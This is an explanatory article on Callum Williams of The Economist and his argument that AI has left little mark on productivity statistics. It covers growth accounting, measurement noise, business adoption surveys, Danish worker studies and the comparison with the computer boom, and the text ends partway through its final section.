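# Callum Williams on the absence of AI in productivity statistics

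## Who is Callum Williams, and how could AI show up in productivity statistics?

Callum Williams is a senior economics writer at The Economist, the London weekly. Since 2023 he has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) has left little or no mark on national productivity figures, however fast the technology improves. Productivity is how much an economy produces per hour worked. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the Chicago economist Chad Syverson likens its growth to a speed limit on living standards, because incomes per head cannot keep rising for long without it. Investors have bid up technology shares because they believe AI will make productivity grow faster, and some American policymakers expect the same, so it matters whether that faster growth has begun.

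Williams studied at Oxford, Harvard and Cambridge and wrote *The Classical School*, a history of early economics told through twenty lives. In early 2025 he told Steve Hsu, a physicist and AI entrepreneur, on Hsu's podcast Manifold that his writing on AI had "definitely been on the more bearish side of things", meaning pessimistic. His doubts were about what businesses have done with AI. He called the technology itself "completely amazing" and said he uses it all the time. He also said he has distrusted his own wishes since Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, when he noticed that he half wanted the economy to suffer and was looking for signs that it had.

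### Which articles are his

The Economist prints no bylines, so attributing an article to Williams requires outside evidence. For his early work, that evidence is good. In July 2023 Arjun Ramani, then the paper's global business and economics correspondent, told newsletter readers that "my colleague, Callum Williams, and I" had written that week about how slowly firms take up new technology. A blogger, The Reductionist, reprinted the passage in *AI Vey (Shared as a Public Service.)*. Another Economist newsletter introduced an article comparing AI with the tractor, which American farmers were slow to buy. This is probably the same article, but the newsletter credited it only to "my colleagues", so it is not enough on its own to show that Williams wrote it.

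The Manifold interview is Williams's fullest statement in his own voice. *Fired alarm*, a later Economist podcast episode on AI and the labour market (14 May 2026), lists him as a guest.

It is unconfirmed whether Williams wrote two widely read Economist articles on AI. "What happened to the artificial-intelligence revolution?" appeared in July 2024, and the Australian news site The Nightly reprinted it as *Big tech invests $400 billion as it turns blind AI to worries*. The second article, from November 2025, reported that business use of AI was stalling, and The Nightly reprinted it as *Investors bet on AI boom even as business adoption but workplace usage*. The site credits both only to "The Economist". The July 2024 article rates the Census Bureau's survey of American firms as the best source on AI use, and Williams told Hsu the same thing seven or eight months later. But colleagues who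 share an office and an editorial line would be expected to favour the same survey, and Williams went from "I've written" to "we've written" in a single sentence when he described the AI coverage to Hsu.

Guessing who wrote an Economist article from its views is risky. In February 2026 the paper published a sceptical article on the missing AI productivity boom, reprinted as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. A reader who knew Williams's views might well have assumed he wrote it. But Alex Domash, an economics correspondent, presented the subject on the paper's podcast, in *Bot the difference*. That doesn't prove Domash wrote the article, but it is better evidence of authorship than a match with Williams's views. Several people at the paper, including Williams, are sceptical about the boom.

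### What the statistics measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a given period. It includes a loaf of bread but doesn't count the baker's flour again. Statisticians can calculate it by adding household consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports, which are produced abroad. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation.

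Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked or, in some countries' figures, per worker. The St. Louis Fed's *Artificial intelligence and aggregate productivity* defines it simply as real GDP divided by hours. The official American headline figure is a little narrower because it excludes farms and government.

Productivity growth moves in a narrow band. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, American output per hour rose by about 3 per cent a year, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), against a long-run average nearer 2. Arguments about an AI boom are roughly about a difference of that size. It would matter over time, because output per hour doubles in 35 years at 2 per cent annual growth but in about 23 years at 3 per cent.

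Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, software and buildings for each hour they work, which economists call capital deepening. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, gave Vanek Smith (2026) the example of a building site, where a worker with a digger gets more done than a worker with a shovel. Output per hour can also rise because workers are more skilled. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth left over after counting growth in both labour and capital. If better planning of the site lets the same worker shift more earth with the same digger, the gain counts as TFP.

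The usual way to separate these starts from a production function:

Y = A × K^α × (q × H)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, H is hours worked and q is the average skill embodied in an hour. A is TFP. The exponent α is capital's share of national income, commonly a third or a bit more. Dividing both sides by H and taking growth rates gives the growth-accounting identity:

labour productivity growth = α × growth of capital per hour + (1−α) × growth of q + growth of A

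The middle term is the contribution of workforce skills. Statisticians don't observe A directly, so they measure everything else and call the remainder TFP. That remainder also includes any errors in the other terms.

The table works the identity through with invented round numbers, setting α at 0.4.

| Invented figures, per cent a year | Ordinary year | Data-centre boom | AI in wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
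| Growth of capital per hour | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Contribution of capital deepening (0.4 × the line above) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Contribution of workforce skills | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| TFP growth | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| **Labour productivity growth** | **2.0** | **2.8** | **2.8** |

Labour productivity growth rises by the same 0.8 points in the last two columns, in one case simply because the country installed a lot of servers, and in the other because firms learned to get more from the people and machines they already had. The headline figure alone does not show which of these happened.

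### Three routes into the figures

AI can move these numbers by being built, by being sold and by being used.

AI first shows up through the building of data centres, which counts as investment and therefore as part of GDP, whether or not they are ever used. The BIS, a bank for central banks, estimates that spending on data centres and factories for IT equipment has risen to 0.8 per cent of GDP in the United States and more than 1 per cent in Australia. The Richmond Fed estimated in 2026 that AI investment had already contributed more to American GDP growth than the dot-com boom did.

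Imports offset part of this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company spends \$100m on a server hall, including \$70m on imported chips. Investment rises by \$100m, imports rise by \$70m, and GDP rises by \$30m. That \$30m doesn't automatically raise output per hour, because electricians and builders work hours to produce it. The larger effect on labour productivity comes later, through capital deepening, as the new servers join the country's stock of equipment at their full \$100m. TFP could rise or fall. As the St. Louis Fed points out, it depends on whether output rises by more than the capital stock does, and a hall full of idle servers would lower TFP.

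AI could also show up in productivity statistics through sales of AI services, which include subscriptions and the fees that software developers pay each time their programs call a model. These sales have been small compared with spending on construction. The Economist's November 2025 article cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI revenues were running at about \$50bn a year worldwide, less than 0.2 per cent of American GDP. Even so, an industry with sales equal to 0.2 per cent of GDP would add a tenth of a percentage point to national productivity growth if its own productivity grew by 50 per cent in a year.

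Sales to other firms also don't raise GDP by themselves, because they count as inputs, like the flour a bakery buys. If a law firm pays \$1,000 for an AI subscription and keeps drafting the same wills at the same prices, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by \$1,000 and the law firm's falls by \$1,000. The subscription raises total GDP only if the lawyers use it to produce more or better work.

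The third route is using AI to make other things, as the lawyers do. If they draft twice as many wills in the same hours, or the same number in half the hours, output per hour rises in an industry outside computing. Most people mean this when they talk about an AI productivity boom, and Williams says he cannot find it. This route could also add more to growth than the other two. Construction adds to growth only while construction spending is rising, and a boom in building railways or holiday flats would have the same effect. The AI industry's own sales start from a tiny base. Law, retail, health care and haulage are most of the economy, so a modest gain across all of them would outweigh a spectacular one in Silicon Valley. "Businesses are the ones who drive productivity growth", Williams told Hsu.

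People who sell AI make the same distinction. In Me, Myself, and AI's *Science, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2025), Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, distinguished between the near-term boost from chips and data centres and the longer-term gains as companies and households use the tools. So the two sides agree on what would count as success but disagree about when the gains will come and how large they will be.

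### Why the figures are noisy

Even a real productivity gain from using AI could be hard to see for a while. American agencies publish quarterly growth as an annualised rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The 1.8 per cent labour productivity growth that the Taipei Times quotes for the fourth quarter of 2025 is therefore a rise of under half a per cent in the quarter itself. An error of a quarter of a per cent in measuring output or hours would shift the published rate by a full percentage point. Such errors are normal because statisticians issue their first estimates before all the returns are in and revise them later, sometimes years later. Coyle (2025) added that many statistical agencies, above all the American ones, were "in disarray".

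Hours worked are hard to measure accurately. If an employee uses a chatbot to finish early and spends the afternoon on personal errands, but the firm still reports an eight-hour day, measured productivity doesn't rise. Unrecorded evening work makes output per hour look higher than it is. The mix of workers also affects average output per hour. When a low-paid sector sheds staff, the national average rises even though no remaining worker produces more.

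The business cycle also affects measured productivity. A restaurant kitchen turns out far more meals per cook on a full Saturday than on a quiet Tuesday, with the same cooks and ovens. Similarly, firms across an economy hold on to staff in a slump, which lowers output per hour, and work them harder in the recovery, which raises it. A utilisation adjustment removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a TFP series with this adjustment, using changes in hours per worker as a clue to effort, because firms that need more from their staff tend to lengthen the working week and quicken the pace together. The series leaves out capital deepening because it measures TFP rather than labour productivity, and the adjustment then removes cyclical changes in intensity. Press accounts emphasise different parts of this. The Taipei Times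 describes the series as stripping out cyclical intensity, while The Economist's February 2026 article describes it as excluding the effect of investment.

The most serious of these problems is measuring quality. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing the money spent on a product by an index of its price, which works well only if the product stays the same. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) notes that AI models keep improving without a matching change in price. Much AI is also now bundled into search engines and office software, where it should count as an improvement in quality but often goes unrecorded. The national accounts also leave free use of AI out of household consumption. Coyle and Poquiz cite about 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers in May 2025 against some 400 million weekly users, so about 96% of users paid nothing. Statistical agencies were also not collecting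 data on which AI services firms buy. Coyle and Poquiz expect an economic transformation to show up in official statistics only after long lags.

GDP misses the value that households get from free chatbots, but this weakens a sceptic's case less than it first appears, because Williams's claim is about businesses. When a business does the same work in fewer recorded hours, the full gain appears in measured productivity, whatever it paid for the software. Unrecorded quality is the more serious difficulty. If a consultant uses AI to write a better report for the same fee in the same time, she has produced more, and the statistics will miss it. But statistics have always missed some improvements in quality. These omissions could hide an acceleration only if the amount missed each year were growing, and by enough to matter against a band of 2 or 3 per cent.

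## What does Williams say the figures show?

The fullest statistical case for Williams's position is The Economist's July 2024 article on the missing AI revolution. Its print headline was "A sequence of zeroes", according to the blog post *Seven Weeks on Artificial Intelligence Progress* (2024). Williams may or may not have written the article, but he reached the same conclusion on Hsu's podcast in March 2025.

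### The productivity figures of 2024

The Economist measured productivity in three ways. Real output per employee in the median rich country was not growing. American output per hour was still below its pre-2020 trend. Surveys of purchasing managers around the world, which come out sooner than official figures, showed no surge either.

All three figures have limitations. The median rich country is the one in the middle of the ranking, so a surge only in America would not change the median. Output per employee can also fall when people work shorter weeks, even if they get more done in each hour. The American figure avoids that problem by using hours, but the article did not say which years its trend covered, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

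Purchasing managers report each month whether output, orders and staffing rose, fell or stayed the same. If output is rising at many firms and staffing at few, productivity is probably improving. But a manager gives the same answer whether output rose by 1 per cent or 10 per cent, so the surveys are better at showing how widespread an improvement is than how large.

Figures like these could rule out a large AI effect in mid-2024, but not a small one. According to the article, 5 per cent of American businesses had used AI in the past fortnight. If those businesses produced 5 per cent of output and AI had made each of them 10 per cent more productive, a generous assumption, national output per hour would have risen by 0.5 per cent over the year and a half since ChatGPT appeared. Ordinary revisions to the figures could hide a rise of that size.

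Workers thought much larger gains were possible than any national figure showed. The article cited a survey of 100,000 Danish workers by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in which the average respondent expected ChatGPT to halve the time needed for about a third of work tasks. If those tasks fill a third of the day, halving them saves a sixth of the day and raises output per hour by 20 per cent.

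### Jobs, investment and share prices

The Economist then looked for effects on employment. Unemployment across the rich world was below 5 per cent, the share of people in work was near a record, and wages were growing strongly. Workers were not switching employers faster than usual, as they probably would if AI were destroying a lot of jobs. In America the white-collar share of employment was a percentage point higher than before the pandemic, although copywriters and back-office staff were supposed to be among the first to suffer. The Economist also discounted the favourite counterexample, the payments firm Klarna, which credited AI for its shrinking workforce, because Klarna's headcount had started to fall long before.

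This is good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about productivity. A firm that uses AI to produce more with the same staff raises productivity without changing any of these numbers. The white-collar comparison also starts almost three years before ChatGPT's release. The article's figure would be the same if the share had risen by two points up to late 2022 and fallen by one since.

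Investment affects productivity more directly, because firms usually have to spend money to change how they work. Outside the five big technology companies, capital spending by the large American firms in the S&P 500 was likely to fall in real terms in 2024. Business investment in information-processing equipment and software was growing by 5 per cent a year, well below its long-run average. This weak investment suggests that firms were not rebuilding their operations around AI. They may still have been using it, because monthly AI subscriptions count as running costs rather than investment.

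The share-price evidence is the hardest to interpret. Goldman Sachs built an index of companies whose earnings stood to gain most from using AI, such as the grocer Walmart and the tax preparer H&R Block. The index failed to beat the wider market from the end of 2022 to mid-2024. Share prices reflect expected profits, so The Economist concluded that investors did not expect AI to raise its users' profits.

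That conclusion goes a little too far. The wider market included the big technology companies, whose value had risen by \$2trn in a year, so keeping pace with it would have been hard. And profits are a poor guide to productivity where competition is fierce. If every grocer uses AI to cut its costs and then cuts its prices, the gains go to shoppers rather than shareholders, even though output per hour has risen. Goldman has since gone through company results for the fourth quarter of 2025 and found "no meaningful relationship" between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, according to the news site The Insider.

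### The flat "No"

The 2024 article found "little evidence" of a productivity surge. Williams was blunter on Manifold, where he asked whether AI was affecting jobs or productivity growth and answered "No". He compared the optimists with forecasters who had predicted a Russian recession for 2023 and, when it didn't come, moved the date to 2024. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, people told him adoption would take off in 2024. In 2024 they told him to wait for the autumn, or for early 2025.

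He also said that many economists at prestigious universities were "just very oddly unwilling to face this problem, even to discuss it". He named nobody, and it isn't clear whether "this problem" was the slow take-up of AI or the lack of any effect. Some prominent economists did discuss the productivity figures, and not all of them agreed with him. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, noted in a speech at Stanford that American productivity growth since late 2022 had outpaced its pre-pandemic trend. He suggested that generative AI and other technologies might be the reason, according to the newsletter article *The age of AI today tomorrow when*.

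Williams expected to be proven wrong eventually. The podcast's transcript reads "eventually I'll be proving what I'm sure, but for now", presumably a mishearing of "proven wrong, I'm sure". So his "No" described the figures in early 2025 and was not a forecast. It was still too strong, since the figures could not rule out a small effect.

### The disagreement with Tyler Cowen

Hsu then brought up Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who had argued for years that innovation was slowing down. Hsu said Cowen had given up that argument because engineers had been building AI while he was complaining about stagnation, and that he now expected progress to be very fast. Williams thought Cowen was "way too bullish".

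Williams replied with a distinction borrowed from the investor Peter Thiel between bits, meaning information technology, and atoms, meaning everything physical. He argued that progress in atoms has slowed markedly. Journeys in Britain got faster throughout the 19th century and much of the 20th, then levelled off, and are now getting slower. He said the Empire State Building went up in about a year and the Golden Gate Bridge in three (in fact a little over four), and he could not imagine anyone matching that now. He admires AI, but said the idea that it "by itself undoes all of that stagnation" is "just completely wrong".

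Hsu objected that microchips are made of atoms too, and engineers have improved them by factors of a million. He added that some of the slowdown comes from physics, since an aircraft's fuel use rises steeply with speed. Williams answered that regulation matters as much as technology, and that airliners could fly 20 to 30 per cent faster if the rules allowed it.

Williams's examples concern speed and quality rather than productivity statistics, but the argument implies that large gains in some industries would raise national productivity growth only slightly. If AI doubled productivity growth from 2 to 4 per cent in industries that make up a fifth of the economy, and did nothing for the rest, national productivity growth would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. A builder who uses a chatbot to draft a planning application in minutes still has to wait for the planning committee.

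Some later data fit this picture. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since the arrival of generative AI, productivity in America's information sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive* (2026) shows that information and communications technology contributed more than any other industry to Britain's productivity growth in 2023–25. But the industry contributed even more in 2010–19, mostly because of better mobile coverage and faster broadband, so its recent lead is weak evidence of an AI effect.

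Cowen's own statements are more guarded than Hsu's summary. In *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a podcast from the software company Sana, he describes adoption as the bottleneck and expects productivity gains to come more slowly than many people think. Cato Institute's *AI must we act now* reports that he has also signed a statement by economists, AI researchers and technology figures that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring untold riches. He and Williams are fairly close on timing but differ on how much of the economy AI can eventually speed up.

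### What he has said since

By May 2026 Williams was talking about jobs. The summary of his episode of The Economist's podcast says AI "boomers" may be right about a revolution in the labour market, but stresses how unprecedented it would be. The Economist published an unsigned article on the same theme, *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), the same day. Williams may well have written it; the evidence for this is similar to the evidence linking Domash to the February article.

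The article cites a 2012 paper in which Robert Gordon of Northwestern University found that, since 1300, GDP per person in the world's most advanced economy had never grown by more than about 2.5 per cent a year. Even steam power spread slowly. By 1830, half a century after James Watt's improvements, all the steam engines in Britain produced about 160,000 horsepower, equivalent to 1,000 modern cars.

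Williams derives a test from this. If AI were about to put large numbers of people out of work, American GDP per person would grow by more than 2.5 per cent a year while real wages stayed weak and corporate profits jumped. America did not pass that test in 2025, when total GDP grew by 2.2 per cent and GDP per person by less. But the test is demanding. Growth in output per hour could rise from 1.5 to 2.3 per cent, which most economists would call a boom, without growth in GDP per person ever reaching 2.5 per cent. A single year above 2.5 per cent would not prove much either, because growth often exceeds that rate after a recession.

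The article also concedes that advances in AI could make current data obsolete. The Economist's leader that week was titled "Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse", according to IWB Blog's *Should we fear an AI induced jobs apocalypse* (2026). National averages may already be missing some of the damage. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026 and thinks AI may be partly responsible, though The Economist replies that graduates were struggling before ChatGPT.

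As far as is known, Williams has neither withdrawn nor repeated his "No" on productivity in 2026. His colleagues have shifted slightly. In February 2026 The Economist estimated that AI had added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to American productivity growth over the previous year, but called its estimate "almost certainly too generous".

### The 2024 figures against today's data

The American claim has held up least well of the three productivity claims from 2024. Syverson puts growth in output per hour at about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. The Chinese journalist 冯 (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, puts it at 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019.

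Whether that is above or below trend depends on which trend is used. Briefly's *AI is everywhere, but nowhere in recent productivity data* quotes a rate of 1.5 per cent a year for 2007–19. The table compares that rate, the long-run average and the pace of the computer boom with the path that Syverson's and Furman's estimates imply together. It starts each trend at the end of 2019 and assumes that Furman's estimate runs to early 2026.

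| Trend growth, per cent a year | Output per hour in early 2024 | Output per hour in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (2007–19) | about 2% above trend | about 4% above trend |
| 2.0 (long-run average) | roughly on trend | less than 1% above trend |
| 3.0 (computer boom) | about 4% below trend | about 5% below trend |

On today's figures, the 2024 claim is true only if the trend was steeper than about 2 per cent a year, and the trend in the years just before the pandemic was not that steep. The claim may still have been right on the figures available in July 2024, which statisticians have since revised.

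The starting date also affects the growth figures, because measured productivity jumped early in the pandemic and then fell back. Syverson thinks this swing was mostly spurious, caused by changes in who was working and how hard. Growth looks dismal when measured from the peak, and could look better than it was when measured from mid-2022, after productivity had fallen back. Furman's figure starts before the jump and is almost the same as Syverson's, so the pickup is probably real.

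The 2024 picture has changed less abroad, at least in Britain. Output per hour there grew by only 2.5 per cent between 2019 and the end of 2025, according to Aubrey (2026), in *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics*. That is about 0.4 per cent a year. A measure that takes its job numbers from tax records gives 5.5 per cent, still under 1 per cent a year. Because the choice of jobs data more than doubles the measured growth rate, a modest AI effect in Britain would be very hard to find.

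America's faster growth does not in itself contradict Williams, because AI may have had little to do with it. The pickup began when spending on AI was still tiny. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the pickup probably reflects factors older than generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Furman guesses that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, which would be less than a twentieth of the roughly 14 per cent rise in output per hour over that time.

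## Why might AI spread without raising productivity, and is the computer a fair comparison?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. AI optimists like to cite this remark, now known as the Solow paradox, because computers did eventually raise productivity. Williams's colleague Arjun Ramani drew a gloomier lesson from the same history.

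### The computer boom

American output per hour grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, then at about half that rate for two decades, even as firms bought more computers. *The A.I.-Profits Drought and the Lessons of History* (Cassidy, 2025) recounts economists' competing explanations. Some blamed bad management, some thought computers mattered less than steam or electricity had, and others doubted the statistics. Growth picked up in 1996, to about 3 per cent a year.

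Part of the revival came from the computer industry, which was making far more powerful machines for the same money. But industries that used computers and didn't make them improved too. Retailers such as Walmart used barcodes and computerised stock records to track what was selling. They and their wholesalers reorganised warehouses and deliveries around that information, so each worker moved more goods. The revival faded after about 2003, and growth eventually fell back to about 1.5 per cent a year.

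Eight years of growth at 3 per cent rather than 1.5 leave output per hour about 12 per cent higher. Ramani's newsletter of July 2023, reprinted by The Reductionist, called the gain "not particularly large" and said it barely lifted Western economies above their usual 2 per cent or so. That understates the change in America, where growth doubled, but is more accurate for Europe. In Brookings' *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026), Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University says productivity has grown much faster in America than in Europe since the 1990s, and that much research links this to America's quicker adoption of computers and software. Europeans could buy the same computers, so availability alone was not enough to produce the same growth.

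### Why firms might be slow

Ramani asked economists at a conference that summer whether AI might do better than computers did. Nearly all gave some version of "Possibly, but it will take longer than you might think." He and Williams had just written about diffusion, the spread of a technology across firms and places, which may have slowed over the past two decades. Some bosses had not stored their data in a form AI models could use, and others feared the legal risk of sending it to an AI company. About 40 per cent of small American firms were not trying to use AI.

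Williams gave more explanations on Manifold in 2025. He was most confident that consumers take up new technology quickly and businesses slowly. Citing OECD data, he said it took until about the mid-2000s for half of American businesses to have a website. With AI, the gap is small if any use at work counts as business use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that in November 2025 about 50 per cent of Americans used generative AI outside work and 41 per cent of workers used it for their jobs. But only 12 per cent used it at work every day.

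Another explanation was managers' incentives. Hsu's company sells AI that answers customer-service calls for less than a tenth of a person's hourly cost, yet few call centres had bought it. A manager who replaces 80 per cent of his staff with software loses most of what he manages, and he takes the blame if the software fails. Williams recognised this as a principal-agent problem, in which the person making a decision has different interests from the firm. Hsu was explaining his own slow sales, so his account needs some caution.

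The Economist suggested something similar in November 2025, that middle managers might set up AI projects to please their superiors and quietly wind them down later. It cited a survey by the software firm Dayforce, in which 87 per cent of executives but only 57 per cent of managers used AI on the job. This is weak evidence, because managers may have found less use for it. Blandin and his co-authors have better evidence that management affects AI use. They found that differences in the workforce explain between a third and a half of America's lead over six European countries in using AI at work. How well firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use AI explain most of the rest. Neither the survey nor this research shows that managers are protecting their own jobs.

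Williams was "thinking out loud" when he suggested that firms have become larger and more bureaucratic since the days of the tractor, and so adopt technology more slowly. But large firms have adopted AI faster than small ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 staff use it, against less than 20 per cent of those with four or fewer. However, a large firm can count as a user even if only one department uses AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57 per cent of American firms with AI use it in only one to three business functions, such as marketing or IT. Williams may still be right that big firms are slow to make deeper changes.

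His point about new firms, which he also offered tentatively, has held up less well. He said AI optimists were relying on new companies to displace old ones, and that Americans were starting far fewer businesses than in the 1960s and 1970s. In the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), John Haltiwanger of the University of Maryland agrees that entrepreneurship declined for decades. But he says a new surge in 2025 and 2026 has taken business formation above its pandemic peak, and that AI is an important reason. Many of the founders work alone, so it is unclear how much business they will take from established companies.

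Williams also worried that AI could lower productivity by making text so easy to produce that firms end up with too many low-value documents. He compared this with the way America's tax code grew as typing and printing got easier, though he called such correlations "very simplistic". Hsu added that he had sat through half an hour of a colleague's presentation before realising that a chatbot had written it. The Economist has since cited research by Yvonne Chen of ShanghaiTech University and colleagues, who found that AI helps weaker workers produce something good enough but can lead better ones to work less hard.

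In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report that 35 per cent of the new AI-related work in the Danish jobs they studied consists of checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. AI also created extra work for one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot, mostly because their pupils used it.

### The Census figures

Williams's main evidence for slow adoption is the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses. He told Hsu that the bureau asks whether firms are "meaningfully using AI to do something big". At the time, it actually asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A bakery that had used a chatbot to invent one recipe could therefore answer yes, while a manufacturer whose accounts department relied on AI might answer no.

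According to Williams, the share of firms using AI rose from 4 or 5 per cent in September 2023 to about 7 per cent in early 2025. He put it at 12 or 13 per cent when weighted by employment, so that larger firms count for more. In November 2025 The Economist estimated that the weighted share had fallen by a percentage point to 11 per cent, with a sharp drop among the largest firms. This figure is the share of American workers whose firms use AI, whether or not they use it themselves, although the article called it the share of Americans using AI at work.

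Allen reports that the unweighted share still grew by 68 per cent, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7 to 9.6 per cent. So smaller firms were taking up AI while some of the largest reported giving it up.

The Census Bureau changed its question that same November to ask about AI use "in any business function", and the reported share nearly doubled to 18 per cent. Actual use can't have doubled in a few weeks, so the old question had missed a lot of it. Ramp, a fintech firm that publishes its own adoption figures, argued in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that software companies did not know how to answer the old question, and that it missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service.

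| Period | What the Census Bureau asked about | Share of firms using AI | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 4–5% | – |
| February 2024 | Producing goods or services | 5.4% | – |
| Early 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 7% | 12–13% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 9.6% | – |
| November 2025 | Producing goods or services | – | 11% |
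| November 2025 to January 2026 | Any business function | 18% | 32% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% | – |
| December 2026 | Any business function | 25.0% | – |

The December figure, from Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, counts establishments. Adoption has therefore risen by about seven points in a year under the new question. Williams had mocked optimists for repeatedly postponing the take-off, but in 2026 adoption was 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

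The stall in AI use that The Economist reported now looks like a pause. Its article cited a survey by Alex Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues, which found that daily use of generative AI at work barely changed between August 2024 and August 2025. Allen's figures from the same survey show a rise from about 9 to 12 per cent between November 2024 and November 2025, so the choice of month made a big difference. The article had allowed for a pause, noting that the spread of home computers slowed in the late 1980s before taking off in the 1990s.

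Other surveys give much higher figures. One by the Atlanta Fed estimates that 78 per cent of American workers are at firms that use AI. Allen thinks the Census survey is still the best source for the share of businesses using AI, but about 57 per cent of American firms have fewer than five employees, so that share is a poor guide to the typical worker. How much people use AI matters most for productivity. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, the most common answer, from 35 per cent of executives, was no more than an hour a week.

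### What happened in Denmark

The Danish studies show both what workers thought AI could do and what happened next. For *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) sent a survey to 100,000 people in 11 occupations, including law, teaching and software development, and about 18,000 completed it. Respondents thought AI could halve the time they spent on a third of their tasks, which would save a sixth of the working day and raise output per hour by 20 per cent. The 11 occupations account for 21 per cent of Danish employment, so the national gain would be about 4 per cent.

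As part of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard ran an experiment in which they told a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks. The workers' own estimates moved towards the experts', but two weeks later they were no more likely to have used ChatGPT. The main obstacles workers named were employers' restrictions and the need for training. Few said they feared losing their jobs.

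In late 2024 Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues, but they already had before ChatGPT existed. Two years after its launch, using chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or recorded hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, put the average time saving at 3 per cent.

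This does not show that productivity did not change. According to The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages*, only 3 to 7 per cent of the time saved turned into higher pay. At that rate, even saving a sixth of the working day would raise pay by little more than 1 per cent, an increase too small for the study to rule out. Recorded hours are also a poor guide, because 85 per cent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. If those tasks were useful, output per hour rose while hours stayed the same. The researchers could not check output directly because they had firms' financial accounts only up to 2022.

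The workers' own estimate that they saved 3 per cent of their time is better evidence against a 20 per cent gain. Even if everyone in the 11 occupations had saved that much and used all of it productively, Danish output per hour would have risen by only about 0.6 per cent over two years.

Employers' choices seem to explain part of the shortfall. 7 per cent of workers used a chatbot daily where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, compared with 28 per cent where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and trained staff. With that support, 19 per cent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. This fits Williams's view that firms are the bottleneck.

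### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and others offer a more hopeful explanation, the productivity J-curve. When firms adopt a major technology, staff spend time learning it and redesigning their work. Statisticians count those hours as input but do not count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity falls. It jumps later, when the know-how starts to raise measured output.

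Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 machines a year. The firm then takes five of them off production for a year to redesign the work around AI. It makes 95 machines that year, and measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, although nobody has become worse at the job. The next year all 100 return to production and make 110 machines. Measured productivity rises by 16 per cent, though the true improvement is 10 per cent.

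Pethokoukis (2025), in *Productivity paradox*, argues that the Danish results should encourage optimists, because weak early effects are what economists would expect from a transformational technology. But they would also expect weak early effects from a disappointing technology, so a better test is whether firms are spending a lot of time on reorganisation.

Cassidy describes a study of American manufacturers in which adopting AI brought short-term losses before long-term gains. In Denmark, about a quarter of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting AI into the workplace, but this work seems to take little time. In workplaces that promoted AI, about 17 per cent of chatbot users had new tasks. If those tasks took up a tenth of their time, which is probably generous, integration work would absorb about 0.4 per cent of all users' hours. Uncounted investment of that size could hide a productivity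 gain of half a per cent, but not one of 20 per cent.

The American evidence is similar. Bonney and colleagues found that 66 per cent of firms with AI use it only to help with existing tasks. Most firms are probably not at the bottom of a J-curve, because they have not yet done the reorganising that would take them there.

### How good is the comparison with computers?

The clearest similarity between AI, computers and electricity is that firms need to reorganise to get large productivity gains from them. Blandin recounts the historian Paul David's finding that electric motors were widely available in the 1880s but did not bring large productivity gains until the 1920s. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Similarly,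 a law firm that uses a chatbot to draft the same letters for the same chain of approvals has not yet reorganised its work around the technology.

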